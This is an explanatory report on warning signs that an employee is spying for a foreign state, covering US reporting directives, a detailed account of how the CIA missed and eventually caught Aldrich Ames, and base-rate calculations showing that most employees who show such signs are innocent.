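# Warning signs that an employee has been recruited as a spy, and how reliable they are

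## What counts as a warning sign and who must report it

Counterintelligence means finding and stopping other states' spies. Much of it concerns an organisation's own staff, because an employee with access and colleagues' trust can hand over material that an outsider would struggle to steal. Governments therefore teach their staff to recognise warning signs, also called indicators. These are observable facts about a person's conduct, money, contacts or use of data that security officials believe make it more likely that the person is spying. Staff who notice them are supposed to report them.

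Two American cases come up in almost every discussion of the question. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), did so on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Both were volunteers, meaning insiders who offer secrets to a foreign service unasked. A recruited employee, in the strict sense, is an insider whom a foreign service has persuaded, paid or pressured into working for it. Because a foreign service doesn't have to cultivate a volunteer, colleagues may not see a new foreign friend before the spying begins. Once the service accepts the offer, though, it has to pay and direct a volunteer much as it would a recruit.

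### Where the signs come from

Most of the signs on official lists can be understood as traces of how spies are recruited and run. An intelligence officer looks for someone with access, gets to know them, finds out what they want or fear, and usually begins with small requests. After recruitment, the officer has to keep paying the agent, telling the agent what to get, and collecting it. The main list for American defence staff is in the Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011), better known by its number, Directive 5240.06. The directive has 24 entries on foreign intelligence and separate tables for terrorism and computer networks.

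Foreign contacts and travel can be warning signs because an agent and a handler must meet or pass material somehow, and a third country may be safer for both than the agent's home town. Defence staff must report contact with anyone who has known or suspected links to a foreign intelligence service, visits to foreign diplomatic buildings that a person's job does not explain, short trips abroad that make no sense as a holiday, and trips the traveller could not afford.

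Some warning signs come from the money an agent may be paid for spying. The directive's entry on "unexplained or undue affluence" covers purchases that a salary cannot support, sudden repayment of large debts, and attempts to explain wealth by an inheritance, luck at gambling or a successful business. The last sign is hard to interpret, because an agent with a cover story would give the same explanation as an employee who had really inherited a house.

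Warning signs in the use of data reflect what a foreign service asks an agent to do. The service may want information that the agent's job does not provide. The signs therefore include seeking information the job does not require, volunteering for assignments outside the role, and browsing internal servers well beyond any duty. The agent also has to get the material out of the building, which is why the list covers unauthorised copying, classified papers kept at home, removable drives, and the stripping of classification markings from documents. Another sign is asking a colleague to sign as witness to the destruction of documents when the colleague did not see it happen. The false signature would let an agent keep papers that the records show as destroyed. The list also includes "unwarranted work outside of normal duty hours", which would give an agent time alone in the office, but many ambitious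 people also work outside normal hours.

The fourth family, attitude and conduct, is less closely connected to the process. Some of its signs concern agents who try to recruit others. The defence list includes attempts to draw co-workers into criminal or compromising situations, or to put them under obligation with gifts and favours. Most of the signs concern problems a recruiter might exploit. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) covers these more fully. It governs people with a security clearance, a government's formal permission to see classified information after a background check. They must report one another's alcohol abuse, drug misuse, criminal conduct and unwillingness to follow rules. They must also report apparent mental health problems if there is reason to think these may affect the protection of secrets. Neither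 list explicitly includes a grievance against the employer, although recruiters classically exploit resentment. A colleague who wanted to report a grievance would have to use the catch-all entry on activity that raises doubts about a person's clearance.

### Signs of spying and signs of vulnerability

The lists mix possible effects of espionage with possible causes. An undeclared meeting with a foreign intelligence officer, or a stack of copied files from another department, may result from espionage already under way. Debt, heavy drinking and bitterness may make a person easier to recruit, but most people with these problems never meet a recruiter. Directive 3 puts "unexplained affluence or excessive indebtedness" in a single entry, though the same spy might be in debt before recruitment and affluent once paid.

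The reasoning is clearer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or Directive 4, which officials use to decide who may hold a clearance. Its financial guideline treats debt as a source of temptation, since an overextended person is at greater risk of turning to illegal ways of raising money. It treats unexplained wealth as a possible product of crime, "including espionage". The official lists do not sort their other entries in this way, but one can do it for them:

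| Family | Would follow from spying | Would make recruitment easier |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts and travel | Unexplained visits to an embassy; odd short trips abroad | Close relatives, business or property in a foreign country |
| Money | Sudden repayment of large debts; purchases beyond a salary | Bankruptcy; gambling losses; long-overdue bills |
| Use of data | Unauthorised copying; browsing far outside one's duties | The access itself, which comes with the job |
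| Attitude and conduct | Drawing co-workers into compromising situations | Heavy drinking; drug misuse; private conduct that invites blackmail |

Screening before employment deals mostly with the right-hand column because applicants don't yet have access to secrets. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a guide for job applicants, says they will be checked for conflicting allegiances and potential risk of blackmail.

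Some facts count for or against an employee depending on whether the employee has declared them. Under Directive 4, promptly reporting a foreign contact counts in the employee's favour, while failing to disclose one is a concern in its own right. Many innocent people have foreign friends, but since employees must declare them, a hidden contact should be rarer than a declared one and a stronger warning sign. The distinction is imperfect, because honest people forget forms and a careful spy can declare a friendship while lying about what the friends discuss.

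### The reporting rules in force

Directive 5240.06 applies to the Pentagon's military personnel and civilian employees, and the department writes the directive's requirements into contracts where appropriate. Staff report warning signs to their organisation's counterintelligence office or to the investigative service of their branch of the armed forces. If neither is available, they report to a supervisor, commander or security officer, who has 72 hours to pass the report on. Everyone must take training once a year, but employees who miss it must still report.

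A soldier who fails to report any of the first 22 signs may face punishment under military law, and a civilian may face discipline. For the remaining two, strange foreign trips and unexplained affluence, failure to report is not by itself grounds for punishment under military law. The same exemption covers several of the computer signs, including excessive browsing of internal servers and unexplained stores of encrypted data. The directive doesn't explain the exemption, but a plausible reason is that reporting these signs requires guessing about someone else's finances, holidays or workload, and punishing a wrong guess would be harsh. Still, the exempt signs include some of those most directly related to ongoing spying.

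Critics immediately noticed how broad the duty was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* described the directive as effectively deputising millions of employees as counterintelligence agents or informants. Officials, by contrast, worry that people will say nothing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* calls co-workers and supervisors the first line of defence, but concedes that they often report nothing because they would have to make judgement calls. It directs readers to a shorter list of serious behaviours that require little or no speculation.

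The directive is still in force. It was due to expire on 17 May 2021 unless the department reissued it or certified it as current. In August 2026 it was still listed in *DoW Directives*, the official catalogue of the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, with a third set of changes dated 31 August 2020. Cyberwar.nl's *U.S. DoD Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* reproduces the text as updated in 2017, and its list has the same 24 entries as the 2013 version. The visible change is that new staff have 90 days for their first training, up from 30.

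Directive 3 applies beyond the Pentagon to nearly everyone who holds a clearance or a sensitive post, including contractors. The President, members of Congress and federal judges are exempt. The main change is how much people must report about themselves. They must submit an itinerary before private travel abroad and normally wait for approval. They must report even an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico within five business days. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with foreign nationals in which personal information is exchanged. When the rule took effect, the Defense Logistics Agency overstated it by telling its workforce to report all unofficial foreign contacts, although limited or casual public contact is exempt.

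Further duties depend on the level of clearance. People with access to Secret material must report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and alcohol- or drug-related treatment. Those with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts and property, voting in a foreign election, marriage, a foreign flatmate who stays more than 30 days, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. Anyone who fails to comply can lose their clearance. This partly closes the gap in the defence directive, because a clearance holder who does not report a colleague's unexplained wealth breaches Directive 3 even where military law provides no punishment.

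Directive 4 sets out thirteen guidelines for the adjudicator, the official who receives such information. They range from allegiance to the use of computers, and each lists conditions that raise concern and conditions that reduce it. Debt after a divorce or a medical emergency is less of a concern if the person acted responsibly, and affluence is not a concern if the money came from a legal source. The adjudicator considers the whole person and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Refusing a clearance therefore requires much less than proof, or even strong suspicion, of spying, and an adjudicator may decide that the risk is not worth taking even when the person is almost certainly innocent.

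Both directives took effect in June 2017, and neither appears to have been replaced. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent*, an archived list of the series, runs to Directive 9 and shows no successor to either. In the summer of 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* still directed staff to Directive 3, and *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, a guide from the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, still presented Directive 4 as the common standard. Related vetting rules do change. ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that defence contractors' staff under continuous vetting must now update their background questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Continuous vetting means automated checks of criminal, financial and travel records throughout a clearance holder's career.

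Insider threat programmes form the remaining part of the American system. President Obama ordered them in October 2011, in Executive Order 13587, after the soldier Chelsea Manning passed a vast collection of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Agencies that operate or use classified computer networks must run such a programme. Standards issued the following year require them to bring personnel, security and computer records together and to carry out user activity monitoring, which means logging and analysing what employees do on an organisation's computers. Companies with classified contracts must also report suspicious contacts, behaviour and activities under federal industrial security rules, according to the Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a Pentagon training aid.

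Other employers can get advice from a revised guide to insider threats, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued on 9 September 2026. Any organisation can use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*. The guide covers workplace violence as well as data theft. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists among its recommendations that employers work directly with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour, to intervene before an incident. This is a sensible response to signs of vulnerability, since a person in debt, for example, may need help far more than an investigation.

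Britain has a comparable system. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a government body, vets people at several levels. People with developed vetting, the level for regular access to top secret material, must report significant changes in their circumstances, and their managers contribute to periodic security appraisals. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, the domestic security service, advises businesses and public bodies on insider risk.

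### How to express what a sign is worth

This report uses five terms to describe how much a sign proves. The *hit rate* is the share of spies who show the sign, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of innocent employees who show it. A high hit rate means little unless the false alarm rate is low. For example, every spy who works in a ministry has a building pass, but so does every other employee.

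The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, and it measures how much a sign should affect suspicion. A sign with a ratio of one is equally common among spies and innocent staff, so it should not affect suspicion. A sign with a ratio of ten is ten times as common among spies, while a ratio below one counts in the employee's favour.

How much suspicion a sign justifies depends on its *predictive value*, the chance that a person who shows the sign is a spy. This depends on both the likelihood ratio and the *base rate*, the share of the workforce that is spying. People easily confuse predictive value with the hit rate. Even if most spies had money troubles, it could still be absurd to claim that most people with money troubles are spies. A post-arrest review, the official inquiry into what an employer knew and did before a spy's arrest, can establish that the spy had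 money troubles, but it does not usually count the innocent colleagues who had them too.

Signs of vulnerability probably have high false alarm rates, because so many people drink too much or owe money. Signs of spying under way should have lower false alarm rates, but a careful spy may avoid showing them, which would lower the hit rate too. None of the directives gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate for any sign. For example, they list a colleague's sudden repayment of a large debt as reportable, but include no estimate of how often the money came from an inheritance.

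## The view that the signs are visible and institutions fail to act

On one view, the main failure comes after somebody notices the signs, so it matters little that nobody has measured how reliable they are. Spies spend the money they earn, leave foreign meetings out of their reports and ask about things outside their work. Colleagues see much of this, but each sees only part of it and hardly any of it is recorded. The people who could combine these observations are busy with something else or can't believe that one of their colleagues is a spy. If this view is right, employers would gain more from writing down what people notice, comparing records and acting sooner than from finding better signs.

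Two official inquiries into the Ames case took this view in 1994. In *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accused the CIA of "gross negligence" and of tolerating serious misconduct among its staff. The CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, who conducted the other inquiry, pointed out that Ames had known about all the operations the agency lost, had grown much richer for no established reason, and had a reputation for laziness and poor work. Together, Hitz wrote, these indicators "should have made him stand out". Ames was not arrested until nearly three years after the agency revived its search for a spy in 1991. Hitz blamed the delay on inadequate effort rather than on any cunning by Ames.

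American agencies' insider threat programmes rest on similar reasoning, since pooling records from separate offices is worth doing only if those offices already hold parts of the warning. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was moving towards this approach in 1994, when it wanted the CIA to audit computer use and make staff report any colleague who sought secrets without an apparent need for them. In a statement printed with the committee's report, Senator Howard Metzenbaum said Congress and the administration had also agreed that intelligence staff would file periodic financial reports and give the government access to their financial and travel records.

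### How Ames began

Ames had worked full-time for the CIA since 1962. In September 1983 the agency put him in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to the files on Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States. He also had permission to meet Soviet diplomats in Washington, supposedly to judge whether the CIA might recruit them.

Ames was getting divorced at the time. Under the separation agreement he took on $33,350 of credit card and other debts and owed his wife another $12,600 in instalments. He later told the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, that his situation was not truly desperate, but that he felt great pressure and thought of a trick to get money out of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy and left an envelope at the reception desk containing some information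 he considered worthless and a request for $50,000. The KGB paid him a month later.

Ames says he had meant to stop there. But on 13 June he gave Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat acting as a go-between, several pounds of secret cables that identified more than ten of the best-placed CIA and FBI sources. Arrests in Moscow followed so quickly that by the end of 1985 the CIA's Soviet division knew something had gone badly wrong. Ten of the agents Ames betrayed were executed. He may have received about $2.5 million in all.

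### What colleagues saw

Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1,397,300, more than four times his take-home pay of $336,164, according to FBI evidence that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published. One officer in Rome, where Ames worked from 1986 to 1989, thought his spending "blatantly excessive" and remembered everyone talking about it. Another colleague knew that the Ameses' telephone bills came to $5,000 a month. After returning to Washington, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, and bought a Jaguar, which he traded in for a new one in January 1992. The CIA Inspector General also heard about capped teeth, Italian suits, and servants whom Ames flew to and from the Philippines.

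Ames explained his money by letting colleagues believe that his wife came from a rich family. He had married Rosario Casas, a former cultural attaché at the Colombian embassy in Mexico City, in August 1985. He told friends that her uncle had bought the couple's house because he was delighted by the birth of their son, and he had a letter notarised to make the purchase look like a gift from his mother-in-law. The CIA's security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, but the supposed family fortune seems to have removed the concern, and nobody put anything in Ames's file.

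Ames had to report every meeting with Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, but by July 1985 he had stopped. The missing reports were the warning sign. The meetings were not suspicious in themselves, because CIA officers meet foreign officials as part of their job. FBI officials knew the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times where the reports were. In 1986 CIA headquarters replied that there had been three brief contacts and promised that Ames would send details from Rome. He never did, and neither agency pursued it. The FBI later counted more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

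In Rome, Ames's go-between was Aleksey Khrenkov, an official at the Soviet embassy. At their meetings, Ames handed over documents and usually collected between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash. His colleagues knew about the meetings but assumed he was trying to recruit Khrenkov. A subordinate suspected that Ames was leaving meetings out of his reports. She searched the office database and concluded that he was, but told no senior manager. Researchers have since studied this kind of silence.

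Ames told the Inspector General's team that he had deliberately not filed the reports. Full reports might have let officials spot contradictions, and officials would probably have ended the meetings as a waste of time, leaving him without a pretext for seeing the Soviets. So the gaps were a direct result of his spying. But Ames had been late with reports and expense accounts for years before he became a spy, and anyone who noticed a missing report in 1985 could easily have attributed it to his character.

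**Access.** Former colleagues in Rome told the FBI that Ames took an interest in matters outside his own work. Towards the end of his posting he asked about cases unrelated to any job he had held. He told one officer that he was just keeping abreast of things, and nobody recorded it. Back in Washington he offered to set up a group to review every Soviet case the CIA had, and asked to become deputy chief of its Moscow station. When he asked to work on sensitive Soviet cases again, his supervisor thought the request "brazen", promised to get back to him, and never did.

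Ames needed little skill to get the material out. In Rome he routinely carried classified papers from the office in shopping bags. The CIA had once introduced random checks on people leaving headquarters, but dropped them because they inconvenienced staff. When the FBI searched his office in June 1993, agents found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his duties.

Curiosity of this kind is hard to interpret in an intelligence officer. Hitz's own list of Ames's professional strengths includes a willingness to learn about issues beyond his immediate assignment.

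Ames's drinking was the best-known and oldest sign. In 1973 CIA security staff had to help him home from a Christmas party. In Mexico City in the early 1980s he had a traffic accident and was too drunk to recognise the embassy officer who came to help. A supervisor there recommended that headquarters have him assessed for alcohol abuse. Ames went to one counselling session, and nobody told his next managers, who were about to give him the Soviet counterintelligence job. A supervisor in Rome remembered him being drunk about three times a week. In 1987 he got into a loud argument at an embassy reception, passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. His boss gave him a verbal warning and made no record of it.

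The Senate committee found that Ames never received an official reprimand in 31 years at the CIA. Hitz did find one official security violation, issued in July 1985 after Ames left his office safe open.

The Inspector General was much less sure than the senators that the drinking should have alerted anyone to espionage. Some managers told his team that Ames had not stood out because other officers drank more. Hitz also noted that there are so few spies, compared with the number of Americans who abuse alcohol, that nobody can establish a statistical link. He concluded that drinking alone had no real significance as a counterintelligence indicator. It was still a good reason to keep Ames away from sensitive work.

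### The tip of November 1989

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that he seemed to be living beyond his means. The employee knew that Ames had been short of money before Rome, that he would have known about the operations lost in 1985 and 1986, and that Rosario's family was not wealthy. The tip was unusually good because it connected the money with the losses. It also contradicted the explanation that investigators accepted two years later, which was that the money came from Rosario's family.

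The job went to the only investigator working on the losses. He had recently spent much of a year investigating an overspending colleague who turned out to be innocent. He found the house purchase in public records but found no mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury sent him three reports of large currency transactions by Ames: cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 after Ames returned from Rome.

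That same month the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back in March, the CIA sent him abroad to question a source about a possible spy in another of its offices. In June he went to Europe to assess information from newly opened East German intelligence files. In August a defector claimed that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s. The agency spent more than a year on that lead before deciding it was unreliable. The investigator did run a credit check on the Ameses in September, which turned up nothing unusual but produced a useful list of their banks.

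By then Ames's colleagues wanted to give him a polygraph, or lie detector, test. But they were afraid of alerting him, and his next routine test was due in 1991, so they decided to wait for it.

On 5 December 1990 the investigator finally set out the case in a memo to the Office of Security, which vetted staff. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later published the memo. He described the house, the lack of a mortgage, a Jaguar worth about $49,500 and the three transactions, and he noted that Ames had known about operations the CIA later lost. He then suggested innocent explanations. Ames's mother had died and might have left him money, his wife's family had good political connections in Colombia, and the deposits might have come from credit union loans. By then Ames had moved to the Counterintelligence Center, and the investigator asked for quick action because the centre was running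 out of work to give him that did not require greater access.

The Office of Security checked the credit union and learned that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. It did not approach his other banks, and security officials later said they hadn't known that they had the legal power to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Warned, CIA Left Ames Alone* reports a different defence from the CIA's director, James Woolsey, who said the law required the agency to tell suspects that it was examining their bank records. This may have been a real obstacle, but it was not decisive, because the CIA did obtain Ames's records in 1992, using its powers under the Right to Financial Privacy Act, and in March 1993 he was still assuring his handlers that he saw no sign of suspicion.

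A background check followed in early 1991, and by all accounts the woman who carried it out did it well. Colleagues told her that Ames left his safe open, got many calls from his Soviet and East European contacts in Rome, and had paid cash for a house costing more than $500,000. One said Ames's salary could not explain how he lived, but thought his wife's family had money. Another said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then took the remark back because Ames didn't fit the profile. The security officer who assessed the results decided that they had no counterintelligence implications. The investigator at the Counterintelligence Center thought they contained nothing new to him.

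Ames took his polygraph test on 12 April 1991, the day his background check was finished, but nobody gave the examiner the results of the check. The examiner had heard that there was some question about Ames's wealth, but asked only the routine question, whether he was hiding any financial difficulties. This was a poor question for Ames, who had too much money rather than too little, and he answered no without any sign of deception. He also did not react when asked whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. He did react to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners, and after several hours the examiner stopped the test and recorded it as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

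Ames had already passed once, in a routine polygraph test in May 1986. He reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, but the examiner accepted his explanation that his work made him worry about such approaches.

The last reassurance came in July 1991, when a CIA officer in Bogotá, working from very limited information, reported that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable and had once given away land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. The investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn. The CIA Inspector General estimated that the failure to assign a full-time investigator to the financial inquiry, or to bring in others who could do the work, had delayed identifying Ames by at least two years.

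Suspicion made little difference to what Ames was allowed to see. He had access to data on American double agents while at the Counterintelligence Center. In September 1991 the Soviet division, which had pushed him out a year earlier, took him back for three months to lead a study of the KGB.

### What finally singled him out

In 1991 the CIA and the FBI set up a small joint team to find the cause of the losses. The team identified 198 CIA employees with past access to the lost cases and picked 29 for closer attention. Its members admitted that the selection was more art than science, and the CIA members relied partly on "vibes". Ames was on everyone's list, but some members suspected other people more.

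In the spring of 1992 a senior official told the investigator to finish the financial inquiry begun in 1989. Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team examined in this way, apparently because he was the only one already known to have unexplained wealth. The tip had therefore been useful. In June his credit card companies reported monthly charges of $20,000 to $30,000. By August the team knew that hundreds of thousands of dollars had passed through his bank accounts.

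Another CIA member of the team had meanwhile been building a chronology of Ames's career and his meetings with Soviet officials. Comparing the chronology with the bank records showed that many of the deposits matched Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin. The money usually went into the bank on the next business day, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities of Aldrich Hazen Ames* (1997).

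The official accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis. The Senate committee wrote that sudden affluence ultimately made Ames the focus of the investigation. Hitz gave more weight to the match between deposits and meetings, because until then the money could have come from Rosario's family, or even from smuggling drugs or emeralds out of Colombia. Officials told Hitz they became certain only in September 1993, when the FBI found a note from Ames to the Russians in his household rubbish. The difference matters for judging the signs, because unexplained wealth got Ames investigated but did not convince anyone that he was a spy until almost three years later, when investigators could tie particular deposits to particular meetings.

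Accounts differ more sharply on how well the CIA and the FBI worked together. Hitz called the case a model of cooperation. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the CIA had kept its information about Ames's finances from the FBI until mid-1991, despite a 1988 agreement to report such concerns promptly. It also criticized the FBI. By August 1992 the joint team had strong circumstantial evidence against Ames, and FBI supervisors knew that he was a leading suspect, but the FBI did not open an investigation of him until after the team's final report in March 1993. Agents arrested him on 21 February 1994.

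### How much was visible at the time

Much of the testimony about Rome comes from interviews after the arrest, when hindsight may have shaped what people remembered. The 1991 background check is better evidence that people saw the signs and that some of them spoke up. Nearly three years before the arrest, colleagues told an official investigator about the money, the cash purchase and the drinking.

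The failure to act is also well documented, and it had been identified years before Ames's arrest. In 1986 a presidential advisory board reviewed the case of Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee who had betrayed operations to the KGB and fled the country. The board found that the CIA's Soviet division had been unable "to think the unthinkable" about its own officers. William Casey, then the CIA's director, demanded changes, but the hunt for Ames still stalled. After Ames's arrest, Hitz gave the agency's director the names of 23 people he thought should be disciplined. According to Metzenbaum, the director sent letters of reprimand to ten of them and one other person, and did not dismiss, demote or suspend anyone.

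It is less clear that the signs pointed to Ames in particular, since troubled and badly behaved officers were evidently not rare. In October 1988 an investigator looking for a spy in another CIA office had reviewed 90 employees and found ten suspects, but reported that there were so many "problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

The Justice Department's review contains the best argument that the CIA and FBI could have caught Ames much earlier. About forty CIA employees had broad access to the lost cases. If the two agencies had listed those employees in 1987 or 1988 and checked each one for sudden wealth or unreported Soviet contacts, Ames would have come under suspicion. His bank records and the records of his meetings already existed.

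This is persuasive, but the search it describes starts from a known disaster and a short list of people who could have caused it. Finding a spy among all of an agency's employees by looking at their cars and drinking is far harder. The investigators had a disaster to work from only because the KGB arrested so many sources at once, a decision that Ames's handlers told him they regretted. If the KGB had been more patient, the signs would have been just as visible, but the CIA would have had much less reason to look into them.

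The table sets out what happened to each of the four signs in Ames's case.

| Sign | Present | Noticed | Recorded | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes: spending more than four times his take-home pay | Yes, in Rome and Washington | Not in his file in Rome; by the Counterintelligence Center from November 1989 | Slowly: an inquiry opened in 1989, paused in 1991 and resumed in 1992 |
| Contacts | Yes: meetings with Soviet officials missing from his reports | Yes, by the FBI and by a subordinate in Rome | Partly: the FBI's requests for reports were on file, the subordinate's discovery was not | Not until the joint team searched the files in 1991 and 1992 |
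| Access | Yes: questions and documents outside his job | Yes, by colleagues in Rome and supervisors in Washington | Not in Rome | Barely: some limits in 1990, followed by new access |
| Conduct | Yes: heavy drinking and careless security | Yes, widely | Partly: security memos in the 1970s and a message from Mexico City, but nothing official in Rome | One counselling session and verbal warnings |

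## The view that the signs are too common among innocent people

Aldrich Ames drank heavily, spent far more than he earned and asked questions about other people's work. Other CIA officers did some of these things without being spies. The statistical objection to warning signs is that spies are so rare that a sign common among them and uncommon among everybody else can still point mostly at innocent people. Even if Ames's colleagues saw nearly all the signs, managers who acted on every such observation would have had to investigate a large number of people.

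The best-known statement of the objection is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of whether lie detector tests can find spies among the staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. The council is part of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its panel stressed that its conclusions applied to any screening method of similar accuracy, not only polygraphs. Warning signs are also a screening method, because officials use them to decide which employees to look at more closely.

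### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The panel imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, a randomly chosen spy would produce a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The panel thought real polygraph screening could not be this accurate. Someone still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure, so the panel calculated the outcomes for two possible thresholds.

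| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches about 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Keeps false alarms low | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. At the second, the figure is about one in 20, and the test classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the panel, told IT World Canada that a low threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, but raising it lets too many deceptive people through.

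The likelihood ratio is about 5 at the first setting and about 51 at the second, so stricter evidence is much more informative but turns up less often. Similarly, a rule that flagged only employees who spent four times their pay would catch few innocent people and would have caught Ames, but it would miss a spy who left the cash unspent.

The base rate matters most in these calculations. The panel also imagined giving the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, whereas between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent of spying. A detective who has found the polygraph useful with suspects therefore has no reason to expect it to work on a whole workforce. The same caution applies to an investigator who has found unexplained wealth a useful sign in fraud cases.

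The National Research Council warned readers not to take its exact figures literally because they came from a deliberately simple model, though it expected any realistic model to give results of the same order. It also assumed the number of spies, since the true base rate is unknown. The panel suspected the rate was lower than one in 1,000, noting that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. That count looks too low, because the FBI had also caught another of its agents, Earl Pitts, in the 1990s, but even ten such spies would be only one in 10,000 agents.

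### One sign, then two, in a staff of 3,000

Suppose, for the same calculation, that a smaller employer has 3,000 staff, including 3 spies, and that 80% of spies and 5% of other employees show a certain sign. These assumptions are generous.

The sign flags 80% of the 3 spies, or 2.4 people on average. It also flags 5% of the 2,997 others, or about 150 people. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who are spies, which is 2.4 divided by 152.25, or about 1.6%. So about 98% of the people who show the sign are innocent, even though it is sixteen times as common among spies as among innocent staff. With one spy in 10,000 employees rather than one in 1,000, the predictive value would be below 0.2%.

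Requiring two signs instead of one would flag fewer innocent people. If the second sign is just as good as the first and fully independent of it, 64% of spies will show both (80% of 80%), but only 0.25% of innocent staff will (5% of 5%). That leaves about 2 spies and between 7 and 8 innocent people, a predictive value of about 20%. A manager might reasonably look into nine or ten people. However, requiring both signs raises the chance of missing any given spy from 20% to 36%.

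Independence here means that an innocent employee who shows the first sign is no more likely than any other innocent employee to show the second, and that the same holds among spies. Many of the signs on official lists fail this test because one misfortune produces several of them. A divorce leaves people with legal bills and two households to pay for, and some of them start drinking. Ames was divorcing, in debt and drinking in the same few years, and the divorce accounts for much of the debt. A colleague who noticed all three signs would therefore have had weaker evidence than three independent signs would provide.

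If 40% of the innocent people who show the first sign also showed the second, instead of 5%, about 60 innocent people would show both, and the predictive value would fall from 20% to about 3%. The 40% is an illustration, because nobody seems to have published figures on how often the official signs occur together. The National Research Council found no serious studies of screening that combined several methods, although it saw good theoretical reasons to think that the right combination would help.

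Some pairs of signs should occur together less often among innocent employees. Spying produces both money and hidden meetings, but an innocent employee who inherits money is not obviously more likely to leave meetings with a diplomat unreported. Employers would do better to look for pairs like this than for a long list of personal troubles.

### What an outside lead changes

The base rate rises above one in 1,000 when an employer can narrow the list of suspects. Suppose an employer knows that a particular secret has leaked, and records show that only 40 people had access to it. If one of them is a spy, the base rate is 2.5%. The sign from the worked example would flag the spy four times out of five and about 2 of the other 39 people. Its predictive value would be about 29%, even though the sign itself is no more accurate than before. Two such signs, if independent, would raise the predictive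 value to about 87%.

| Who is being searched, and with what | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 staff with 3 spies, one sign | 2.4 | 150 | 1.6% |
| The same staff, two independent signs | 1.9 | 7.5 | 20% |
| The same staff, two overlapping signs | 1.9 | 60 | 3% |
| 40 people with 1 spy, one sign | 0.8 | 2 | 29% |
| 40 people with 1 spy, two independent signs | 0.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
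| 40 people with no spy, one sign | 0 | 2 | 0% |

This largely reconciles the objection with the Ames case. Money was a good reason to single him out from the forty or so people with broad access to the lost operations, but not from the whole CIA.

As the last row of the table shows, if the spy is not among the 40, the sign will still flag about two people, both innocent. Investigators who feel sure that their list includes the spy will be inclined to believe the sign. The FBI made this mistake with a list that should have included Robert Hanssen.

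### Employees who showed the signs and were innocent

The closest innocent counterpart to Ames worked in the same division. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA began investigating this employee, who had access to some of the lost Soviet cases, in the spring of 1988. The employee had a history of trouble with polygraph tests and had made damaging admissions during them, though none about security. A colleague then reported that the employee was spending more than a CIA salary could explain.

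The colleague was right about the spending, but after a financial investigation the employee showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry lasted a year and tied up the only investigator assigned to the lost cases. The CIA removed the employee from sensitive operations anyway, and more than a year after the inquiry began, CIA investigators still felt unable to rule the employee out completely.

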